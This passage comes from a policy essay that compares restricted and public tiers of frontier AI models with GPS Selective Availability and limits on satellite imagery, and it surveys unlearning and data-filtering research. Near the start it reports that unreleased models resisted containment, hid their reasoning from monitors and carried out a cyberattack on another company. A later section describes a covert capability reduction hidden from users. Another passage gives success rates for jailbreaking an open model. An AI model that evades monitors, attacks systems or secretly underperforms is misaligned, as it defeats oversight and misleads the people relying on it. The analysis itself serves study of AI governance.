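Neither program gives outsiders the strongest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of November 24, Mills (2026) wrote that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

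Mills did not name her sources, but some of the unreleased models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

Anthropic restricts Mythos because of what some users might do with it, so choosing users it trusts solves part of the problem. The employees were worried about controlling the models themselves, which vetting customers doesn't address. According to Mills's sources, the strongest models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Keeping a model inside the company may not be enough either. In July, Fortune reported, models that OpenAI was still testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't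 make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases.

The companies keep every model internal for some time before release, so an unreleased model may be at an early stage of a staged release. If the companies permanently kept their best models for internal use, those models would form a third tier above Mythos and Daybreak Red.

The companies also withhold some of what they discover with their models. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also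 said they were adding safeguards to both internal and commercial models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now, which probably explains why the companies disclosed less about them, although they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

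A secret finding is harder to manage than a restricted model because a company can close an account but cannot take back a mathematical idea once someone has learned it. The company also has to reveal something to protect people. Anthropic and OpenAI urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, because these rest on different mathematics and do not share the older methods' weaknesses. An attacker can infer from that advice that the older methods are worth examining. The companies accepted this risk and brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

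### The parts of GPS and their AI counterparts

One government owned GPS, set the restriction and was the main user of the better service. For Mythos and Daybreak, a private company sets the restriction and most of the approved users are other organizations. Models that a developer keeps for its own staff are closer to GPS in that the provider is also the privileged user.

| Part of the GPS arrangement | AI counterpart in December 2026 |
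|---|---|
| Satellites and ground stations under the operator's control | Models that the developer hosts |
| Standard Positioning Service | Claude Fable 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards |
| Precise Positioning Service | Claude Mythos 5.2; GPT-6.2 Astra with Daybreak Red |
| P(Y)-code, an encrypted signal for approved receivers | GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for approved organizations |
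| Keys inside the receiver | An approved account, which the company can close |
| Deliberate error in every civilian position | Partial: safeguards that act only on flagged requests |
| Specified civilian accuracy of 100 meters | **None.** Benchmark scores describe the public models, but no single figure defines how much weaker they must be |
| President's authority over the size of the error | Partial: the company sets the safeguards and consults the government about access |
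| Receivers that send nothing back | **None.** The company receives every request and knows which account sent it |
| Differential correction | **None that works the same way.** An outsider cannot measure what a fallback answer lacks and add it back |
| Jamming the civilian signal in one region | **None.** A company can block its own service in a region, but other developers' models remain available there |

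## Degrading an ability or withholding it

Selective Availability (SA) and encryption both kept civilians from using GPS as the American military did. SA ended in 2000, but civilians still have no keys to the encrypted signals. Porteous and Kaplan attribute this difference to design, since SA degraded a signal that civilians received, in ways engineers could predict and undo, while encryption denied them a signal. They liken the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to SA, because the underlying model keeps the abilities that the safeguards restrict.

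Masking an ability means releasing everything it needs along with something that obstructs its use, so an outsider can restore the ability by removing the obstruction. Withholding an ability means leaving out something it needs, which an outsider would have to find or rebuild.

Selective Availability (SA) added an error to the civilian signal but left it usable, and a correction station at a known location could measure that error. Encryption withheld the military's P(Y)-code. A receiver needed a key to generate a matching copy of the code, and knowing its exact location did not reveal the key.

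### Why the committee wanted to keep encryption

The National Research Council committee advised the government to set SA to zero immediately, keep the ability to restore it for three years, and then deactivate it. It recommended that encryption stay on, and that the military replace its laborious manual distribution of keys with an electronic system and look into upgrading the encryption.

The committee reasoned that encryption left adversaries with only the civilian code, which the satellites sent on one frequency. American forces could jam that code and keep using the encrypted one on the second frequency. Encryption also made the military signal hard to imitate. Neither benefit required civilian positions to be inaccurate, so encryption stayed useful however well everyone else could navigate. But SA lost much of its military value once an enemy could get accurate positions from a correction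 service or from Russia's GLONASS satellites.

Encryption created problems for civilians too. It added to the cost of WAAS, the planned aviation correction system, and limited some techniques in Earth science and satellite tracking. The committee acknowledged that many civilian users could benefit if the government turned encryption off.

This complicates Porteous and Kaplan's explanation. Encryption may have outlasted SA partly because it withheld a signal instead of masking one, but its aim was also more modest. It only had to keep adversaries from using one signal, whereas SA had to keep adversaries everywhere from reaching a certain accuracy by any means.

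### Surveyors without keys

Civilians could make some use of even the encrypted signal without decrypting it. Surveyors wanted to measure the delay that the upper atmosphere adds, which takes two frequencies, and in the 1990s civilians could read the code on only one. But the satellites sent the same encrypted code on both, so a receiver that could not generate the code could still compare the two copies and measure how much later one arrived than the other. Engineers call this codeless tracking.

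The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. GPS used 1575.42 and 1227.60 megahertz, so the delay on the lower frequency was (1575.42 / 1227.60)² ≈ 1.65 times the delay on the higher one. If the atmosphere adds I meters to the measured distance on the higher frequency, then

difference between the two = 1.65 × I − I = 0.65 × I

A difference of 4.5 meters therefore means a delay of about 7 meters, which the receiver can subtract without ever learning the code.

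The National Research Council found that codeless receivers worked very well in many environments, but were somewhat expensive and needed a much stronger signal on the second frequency than a military receiver did. Their measurements on that frequency were considerably less precise. In a vehicle, they were more likely to lose the signal under trees and took longer to regain their accuracy afterward.

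They also got only part of what encryption withheld. Comparing the two copies corrected for the atmosphere, but it did not give civilians the military code's resistance to jamming or its protection against false signals. Surveyors also still needed differential correction to remove SA, because a shift in a satellite's clock affects both frequencies equally and comparing them does not reveal it.

The government eventually promised to preserve civilians' semi-codeless access to the encrypted GPS signal. According to the Office of Space Commercialization's *Public Notice on Continued Support for Semi-Codeless GPS Access Through 2020*, officials had poorly understood the size and importance of this group of users, so the office collected industry data on their equipment and its economic value. The Department of Defense's *Preservation of Continuity for Semi-Codeless GPS Applications* (2008) then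 set December 31, 2020, as the date for users to move to newer civilian signals. According to Inside GNSS's *PNT Executive Committee Proposes Codeless/Semicodeless Transition Plan*, the government planned to maintain features such as the encrypted signal's minimum strength until a replacement existed. Officials later moved the expected transition to 2023.

The military could presumably make this promise safely because codeless measurements did not help anyone read or imitate the code. The encryption still served its main purpose, even though it did not keep surveyors from getting the measurement they most wanted.

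### Four ways to restrict an AI model

An AI developer can mask an ability by putting classifiers in front of a capable model or training the model to suppress the ability. The developer can also withhold the ability by filtering dangerous material out of the model's training data or releasing a separate, weaker model.

Fable 5 uses classifiers with fallback and has the same weights as Mythos 5, so the whole ability remains in the system that answers the public. In Anthropic's launch tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. GPS users could correct a degraded position afterward, but an outsider cannot correct a fallback answer and can reach the ability only by getting past the classifiers.

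Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, which reports test results and safety findings, gives scores that show what the public loses in ordinary work. The table lists these scores as percentages on three programming tests, along with those of Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
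| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

On the two SWE-bench tests, the safeguards barely lowered Fable's scores. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts triggered a fallback. If fallbacks caused the entire 3.7-point gap between Fable and Mythos, the affected attempts scored on average 3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 points lower than Mythos would have, and the safeguards erased about 70 percent of the new model's lead over Opus. Anthropic gave no separate Fable score for ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the classifiers block that kind of work.

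**A separate, weaker model.** If Anthropic had released only Opus 4.8, the public could not have reached Mythos-level abilities through its service. But everyone would have had a model that scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. The sensitive abilities would also have fallen unevenly. Opus was far behind Mythos at writing exploits, but on the harder part of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, it scored 40 percent to Mythos's 46.1 percent. A weaker model is a poor way to withhold one skill because it reduces all the others as well.

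Developers can suppress an ability by training a model to refuse certain questions, or by "unlearning", which alters a trained model to disrupt what it has learned about a subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the two methods after a small amount of further training. Models trained to refuse recovered the suppressed information almost fully within a few training steps. Unlearning held up better but was still vulnerable. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that people could recover unlearned knowledge without supplying new knowledge, which means that much of it must have remained in the model.

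A low test score cannot by itself show that an ability is gone, because the ability may only be suppressed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity away from a subject while the model runs. The model's score on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge fell from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.90 to 58.05. The method does not change the weights, so anyone who has them also has the full ability.

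In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data to try to produce models that knew little medicine but were otherwise normal. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have truly dangerous abilities. For some models, they removed every document that a classifier marked as medical, and for others they removed only the medical tokens.

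Removing tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Removing tokens slightly reduced performance in biology, the field closest to medicine, but the filtered models showed no measurable loss in other sciences or outside science.

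The researchers then retrained the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The model trained on data with tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as a model that had undergone unlearning, but the model trained on data with documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. Withholding the ability was therefore much more durable than masking it when the filter was precise, but only slightly more durable when the filter was crude.

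Other experiments also favor filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested a case closer to a real danger, filtered out text on dual-use biology and found no loss in general abilities, and the models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge while training the model on filtered data. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as much retraining as a model that was only filtered to match an unfiltered one on medical text. Multiplying this 20 by Rathi and Radford's 13 would be misleading because the experiments differed.

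An ability withheld by filtering a model's training data can be at least partly rebuilt. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on Evo 2, a biological model whose developers had excluded certain viral genomes from its training data. Retraining the model on those genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities.

Filtering also creates a problem for anyone who wants two tiers, because each version needs its own expensive training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoid this by adding small modules to a model and directing what it learns about each sensitive subject mainly into one of them. The developer can then switch a module off for the public and leave it on for approved users. They measure the result as

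compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to do as well / training it actually received

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. In a test with children's stories, retained topics scored 0.95 with modules and 0.96 with filtering, while one excluded topic scored 0.61 with modules and 0.65 with filtering. Even filtering leaves a ratio well above zero, probably because a model can predict much of any text from its general knowledge of language.

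The method also performed nearly as well as filtering in an 800-million-parameter model with virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics among the restricted subjects. When the researchers labeled only half the training data, it did better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 for excluded subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering leaves unlabeled dangerous text in the training data, but with this method much of what the model learned from that text still ended up in the right module.

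Removing the module from the public model would withhold the ability in the strict sense, and no prompt could restore the module. But Roland and colleagues tested only models of up to 5 billion parameters, and their simulated attacker retrained on only about half a million tokens. They expect that an attacker with much more data could partly recover the ability even from a filtered model. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

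That overlap is the main reason to prefer masking. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dual-use knowledge is valuable to legitimate science and that every way of making it less accessible to the model has a drawback. It proposes instead marking hazardous sentences during training, then teaching the model to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. The marker works somewhat like a GPS key. This method may suit a hosted model, where the developer controls who can use the marker, but anyone who downloaded the weights would have the knowledge too.

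### A restriction that users could not see

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, promised to tell users about every fallback. It did not mention that Fable would also give deliberately weaker help with developing frontier AI models, such as work on training systems or AI chip design, without telling the user. That restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card.

The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, also quotes the company's statement that it expected minimal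 effects on the model's behavior otherwise.

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that does little to stop the people most willing to break the terms.

Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhanded way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam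 Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that the policy would also hurt people who develop AI to study diseases.

Anthropic ended the secrecy on June 10, one day after the launch, and apologized. It said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and it revised the system card on June 11. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower and interrupt fewer harmless requests, which let it release the model sooner. It called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might now see more false alarms.

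The restriction itself stayed. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also cited national security, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their own chips and erode an American advantage. Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category.

SA was more open than the first version of this safeguard:

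| What users could know | SA | Fable 5 on June 9 | Fable 5 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the restriction exists | Yes | Only from the system card | Yes |
| How large the loss is | Yes, 100 meters at the 95 percent level | No, only the share of traffic affected | Partly, from the fallback model's test scores |
| Whether it affects a particular result | Yes, it affected every uncorrected position while it was on | No | Yes, from a notice |

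A ship's captain who knew that a position could be off by 100 meters could stay farther from the rocks or buy a correction service, but a researcher who did not know that an answer had been weakened might have abandoned a good idea. The harm would also have spread beyond 0.03 percent of traffic, because anyone working on AI who got a poor answer would have had reason to wonder whether it had been weakened. SA had a milder effect of this kind. The National Research Council found that GPS met every accuracy requirement for timekeeping, yet many telecommunications companies hesitated to use it, partly because of SA.

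Keeping SA secret would not have protected it for long, since a station at a known location would have measured the error. Anthropic's secrecy would probably have worked better, because a researcher seldom knows what the best possible answer would have been and so has no equivalent of the known location to check against. For the same reason, an honest user whom the safeguard flagged by mistake would have had little chance of finding out.

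### Whether masked abilities come back sooner

Porteous and Kaplan's comparison suggests a general argument that masks fail sooner than withholding does. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. A mask leaves the ability within an outsider's reach.
2. Removing an obstruction takes less work than rebuilding an ability.
3. Enough people want the ability to do that work.
4. The provider cannot repair the mask as fast as people defeat it.

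Whether outsiders can access the ability depends on where the model runs. Anyone can study and change a downloaded model in private, but outsiders can use a hosted one only through requests that the company can see and block.

The retraining experiments support the claim that removing an obstruction takes less work than rebuilding a withheld ability. But the advantage of withholding ranged from 1.5 to 13 times in Rathi and Radford's study alone, depending on the filter, and all this evidence comes from models far smaller than Fable. People also may not need to rebuild a withheld ability if they can get it elsewhere. An enemy could get accurate positions from GLONASS without breaking GPS encryption or correcting for SA.

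Demand may explain part of the GPS history that Porteous and Kaplan attribute to design. Ordinary civilians wanted better accuracy and companies could legally sell it to them, so a large industry worked openly to get around SA. Few civilians needed a signal that resists jamming. Surveyors wanted one thing from the encrypted signal, though, and manufacturers found a way to get it. Fewer people have an honest use for an exploit than for an accurate position, and some of them can apply for approved access. Criminals and hostile governments would still want exploits, and they may be willing to spend a great deal to get them.

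SA was also unusually hard to repair, because correction stations would have measured any new pattern of errors too. A company that discovers a way around its classifier can retrain the classifier, which may block that method for all users. It can't fix a model this way after publishing the weights. The argument against masking is therefore strongest for open-weight models, because their developers must decide before release what the model should not know.

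## How long a gap between tiers lasts

The simplest argument that two-tier arrangements are unstable is that a gap lasts only until outsiders can get the same ability some other way. GPS users got around Selective Availability (SA) with differential correction and Russia's GLONASS satellites. A company can repair the safeguards on its own AI model, but it can't control what other developers release, and people who want a restricted ability have more options than GPS users did. They can download an open-weight model, go to another developer, train a copy on a better model's answers, or make many attempts with a cheaper model. By this argument, the gap should close for AI too, and sooner.

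Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, drew that conclusion about hacking and called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He cited a hacker of modest skill who attacked at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were no longer leading models. Uren thought a downloadable model such as Qwen 3.6 could now do the same work.

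The first step of the argument is nearly true by definition, but a lot depends on what counts as the same ability. Differential correction and GLONASS gave civilians accuracy but not the encrypted signal's resistance to jamming, which is still reserved for the military.

The argument also leaves open how long a gap takes to close, and that depends on who is trying to get around it. Leaving aside the pauses in SA, the gaps lasted as follows:

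| Who wanted the ability | Restriction began | Equivalent became available | Length of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor with a second GPS receiver | March 1990 | Differential methods already existed | None |
| Boater near the US coast who would not pay for corrections | March 1990 | Coast Guard beacons, January 1996 | Nearly 6 years |
| Hiker with an ordinary GPS receiver | March 1990 | End of SA, May 2000 | 10 years |
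| Programmer who wanted Mythos-level help with ordinary work | April 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Programmer who wanted such a model to look for flaws in code | April 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Just under 5 months |

Anthropic closed the last two gaps itself by releasing public versions with safeguards, so testing the argument requires looking at what outsiders could get without the company's help.

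### How far open-weight models trail

To express a lag in months, evaluators give an open-weight model a set of tests, find a closed model that did about as well, and count the time between the two releases.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The two figures aren't very consistent. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace 8 points corresponds to almost seven months. The four-month estimate could easily be off by two or three months.

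The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags. It combines results from many tasks into a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which raises an even chance to about 91 percent. CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier.

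*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a more detailed comparison for cybersecurity. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also had the models attack a simulated company network, which involved 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models released four months before it. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

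The latest estimate dates from October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six or seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, also includes an October 2025 estimate of an average lag of about three months.

| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag in months |
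|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | 3 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

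I see no clear trend here, and the choice of test seems to matter as much as the choice of model.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. The longer figure is probably a fairer measure of general ability, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

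All these figures compare released models. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger ones that they use internally, and open-weight models trail those by more.

### What outsiders could do without Mythos

Other models came close to Mythos Preview at finding flaws in software much sooner than at writing exploits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence up to June. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw in a given passage of code is easier than finding that passage among millions of lines. Results from curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, are stronger evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low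 severity, and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. Some of Project Glasswing's results may be due to spending, since the project came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

By August, Z.ai was reporting that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). This is the company's own count and doesn't show that the model could find the same flaws as Mythos. GLM-5.3 also reportedly beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of triggering known flaws, but Epoch AI suspects that leading models have nearly reached the ceiling on that test. GLM-5.3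 did worse than Western models on other security tests.

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which mostly measures skill at writing exploits, put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend among leading models, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The US models ran code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

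Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime, so Z.ai briefly had an authorized tier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released the weights under an MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify them.

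A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. If they are right, the lead lasted a little under five months, from April 7, when Glasswing members got Mythos Preview, to the end of August.

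Other evidence suggests that the lead had shrunk but not quite ended. Barry's figure of six or seven months, counted back from August, gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was released. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a rival's weak safeguards. GLM-5.3 can probably do the kind of thing that made Mythos Preview alarming, but less reliably.

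Outsiders can make the public tier's restrictions less useful without matching Mythos, though. The British and American testers switched off the US models' safeguards, so they compared Kimi K3 with something close to the authorized tier. A member of the public who asked Fable 5 for an exploit in July would have got Opus 4.8 instead, which scored 40 percent on ExploitBench and might have refused. Kimi K3 scored 8 points lower, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On this restricted task, an outside model had almost caught up with the public tier within two months of the tier's launch.

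### Copies and falling costs

Distillation may help explain why the lag is so short. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities and train competing models in authoritarian countries. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Neither claim establishes how much of any rival's ability came from copying. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* favors a simpler explanation, that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been developing this line of models longer than almost anyone.

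Tiers can slow distillation, because a student model needs its teacher's answers to learn from. The public could get no answers from Mythos Preview. When users ask Fable 5 for exploits or are suspected of distilling it, an Opus model answers instead. A student model could still learn programming from Fable, and programming is useful for hacking, but it would have to learn exploit writing from a weaker teacher or through its own practice.

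A distilled model also lasts longer than a GPS correction, which went stale within seconds under Selective Availability. It keeps working after the original model's owner closes the account used to distill it.

Cost limits who can use an ability once it is available, and cost is falling fast. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. After *m* months, then,

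cost = starting cost / 13^(m/12)

which means a drop of about 19 percent a month. If hacking follows the same trend, an attack that costs $1,000 now will cost about $280 in six months and $77 in a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

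Open-weight models can be cheaper still. AISI's attack on the simulated network cost about $85 per run with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A low price can make up for poor reliability. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed model managed 7 of 10. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

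P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. The better model needs two attempts for a 91 percent chance, and Kimi K3 needs 22 for a 90 percent chance. An attacker who can afford 22 runs is then about as well off, provided that the failures don't alert anyone. The simulated network had no active defenders, so failure cost nothing there. Repetition also doesn't help with a task the model cannot do at all, such as the full takeovers that Kimi K3 failed to achieve in any of 41 cases.

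### A fixed service and a moving frontier

The accuracy gap in GPS could close permanently because the authorized service stayed nearly the same. Once civilians using corrections got more accurate positions than soldiers with keyed receivers, the civilians stayed ahead. Porteous and Kaplan note that GPS changed little for more than a decade, while AI models improve almost every month.

Anthropic has replaced its authorized model three times since April. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, Epoch AI lists 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic reports 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. If the test has stayed the same, an outsider who caught up with Mythos Preview in September was soon well behind approved users again.

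Suppose the frontier rises at a steady rate r and outsiders follow L months behind. The gap between them is then

gap = r × L

On Epoch AI's general index, r is 14 points a year and L is 6 months, so the gap stays at 7 points indefinitely, even though each ability reaches outsiders after 6 months. With GPS accuracy, r was close to zero, so the gap disappeared once outsiders caught up. The AI gap would also start to close if the leading developers slowed down and the others did not.

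The value of a permanent lead depends on the harm. An enemy with 10-meter accuracy can hit a warehouse even if American forces have 1-meter accuracy. Similarly, once anyone can download a model good enough to help design a dangerous virus, a better model in the authorized tier does not take that help away. When a harm requires only a fixed level of capability, a tier can only delay the danger. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders compete, so defenders with a consistently better model might keep finding flaws first, though they would still have to fix them in time.

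### Limits on the sharpness of satellite images

Commercial satellite images resemble AI more than GPS does in this respect, because cameras kept improving and foreign companies sold images too. The US government licenses American companies that photograph the earth from orbit and has long limited the detail they may sell. The usual measure of detail is resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A car that takes up 8 square meters fills 2 pixels at a resolution of 2 meters, 32 at half a meter and 128 at a quarter of a meter.

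Foreign supply helped loosen these limits. Russian sellers began offering 2-meter images from Soviet-designed spy satellites in 1992. In 1994 President Clinton allowed American companies to sell images with a resolution of about 1 meter, and Ikonos, the first satellite to provide them, reached orbit in 1999. The government later set the limit at half a meter. Images from European satellites were on sale at about that resolution by 2012, and in 2014, after the American company DigitalGlobe pressed for a change, the Commerce Department relaxed the limit to a quarter of a meter.

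An official gap can last long after customers have found another supplier. A 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Regulators set the limit at 2 meters and kept it there until 2020, when they changed it to 0.4 meters. By then, European half-meter images had been on the market for about eight years.

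The government also rewrote its general licensing rules in 2020 so that restrictions depend on what others sell. A system whose images are no better than those from foreign suppliers faces few conditions. A system with no equal anywhere can face extra conditions, which normally last one year, though the government can extend them to three.

A similar rule for AI would lift a safeguard once a comparable open-weight model was available. By Fasano and colleagues' account, the rule would have allowed Anthropic in September to let the public write exploits with a model at the level of Mythos Preview. But a hosted model that is more reliable or easier to use than the open-weight one could still help more attackers, while a second seller of the same image adds little to what a buyer can already see.

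AI developers have months before rivals catch up. Foreign suppliers of satellite images took much longer, because they had to build and launch a satellite. The permitted resolution of these images improved by a factor of four between 1994 and 2014.

### SA as an interim measure

A restriction that is bound to fail can still be worthwhile if something better replaces it in time. Porteous and Kaplan defend SA on these grounds, since the military developed regional jamming and began work on the M-code while SA was in force. Their view is compatible with the National Research Council's 1995 conclusion that SA would ultimately fail, because the council's committee was assessing SA as a lasting defense rather than a temporary one.

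It is less clear that SA had to last until 2000. The committee estimated that the military needed less than three years to prepare for jamming, so SA could have ended by 1998. Porteous and Kaplan themselves write that Air Force engineers had developed jamming systems by the early 1990s. But the government had no proof that enemies were using corrections, so even weak protection may have seemed worth keeping until the military had demonstrated a replacement.

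The replacements also needed money when defense budgets were flat or shrinking. Porteous and Kaplan argue that civilian demand helped the Pentagon get it. A 1997 agreement linked a second civilian signal, which the Transportation Department would pay for, to a new, exclusive military capability, which the Defense Department would look into. The ground control program for the M-code still cost $6.3 billion before the Space Force canceled it in April 2026. If the government had kept SA until every part of its successor worked, civilians might have had a degraded signal for decades.

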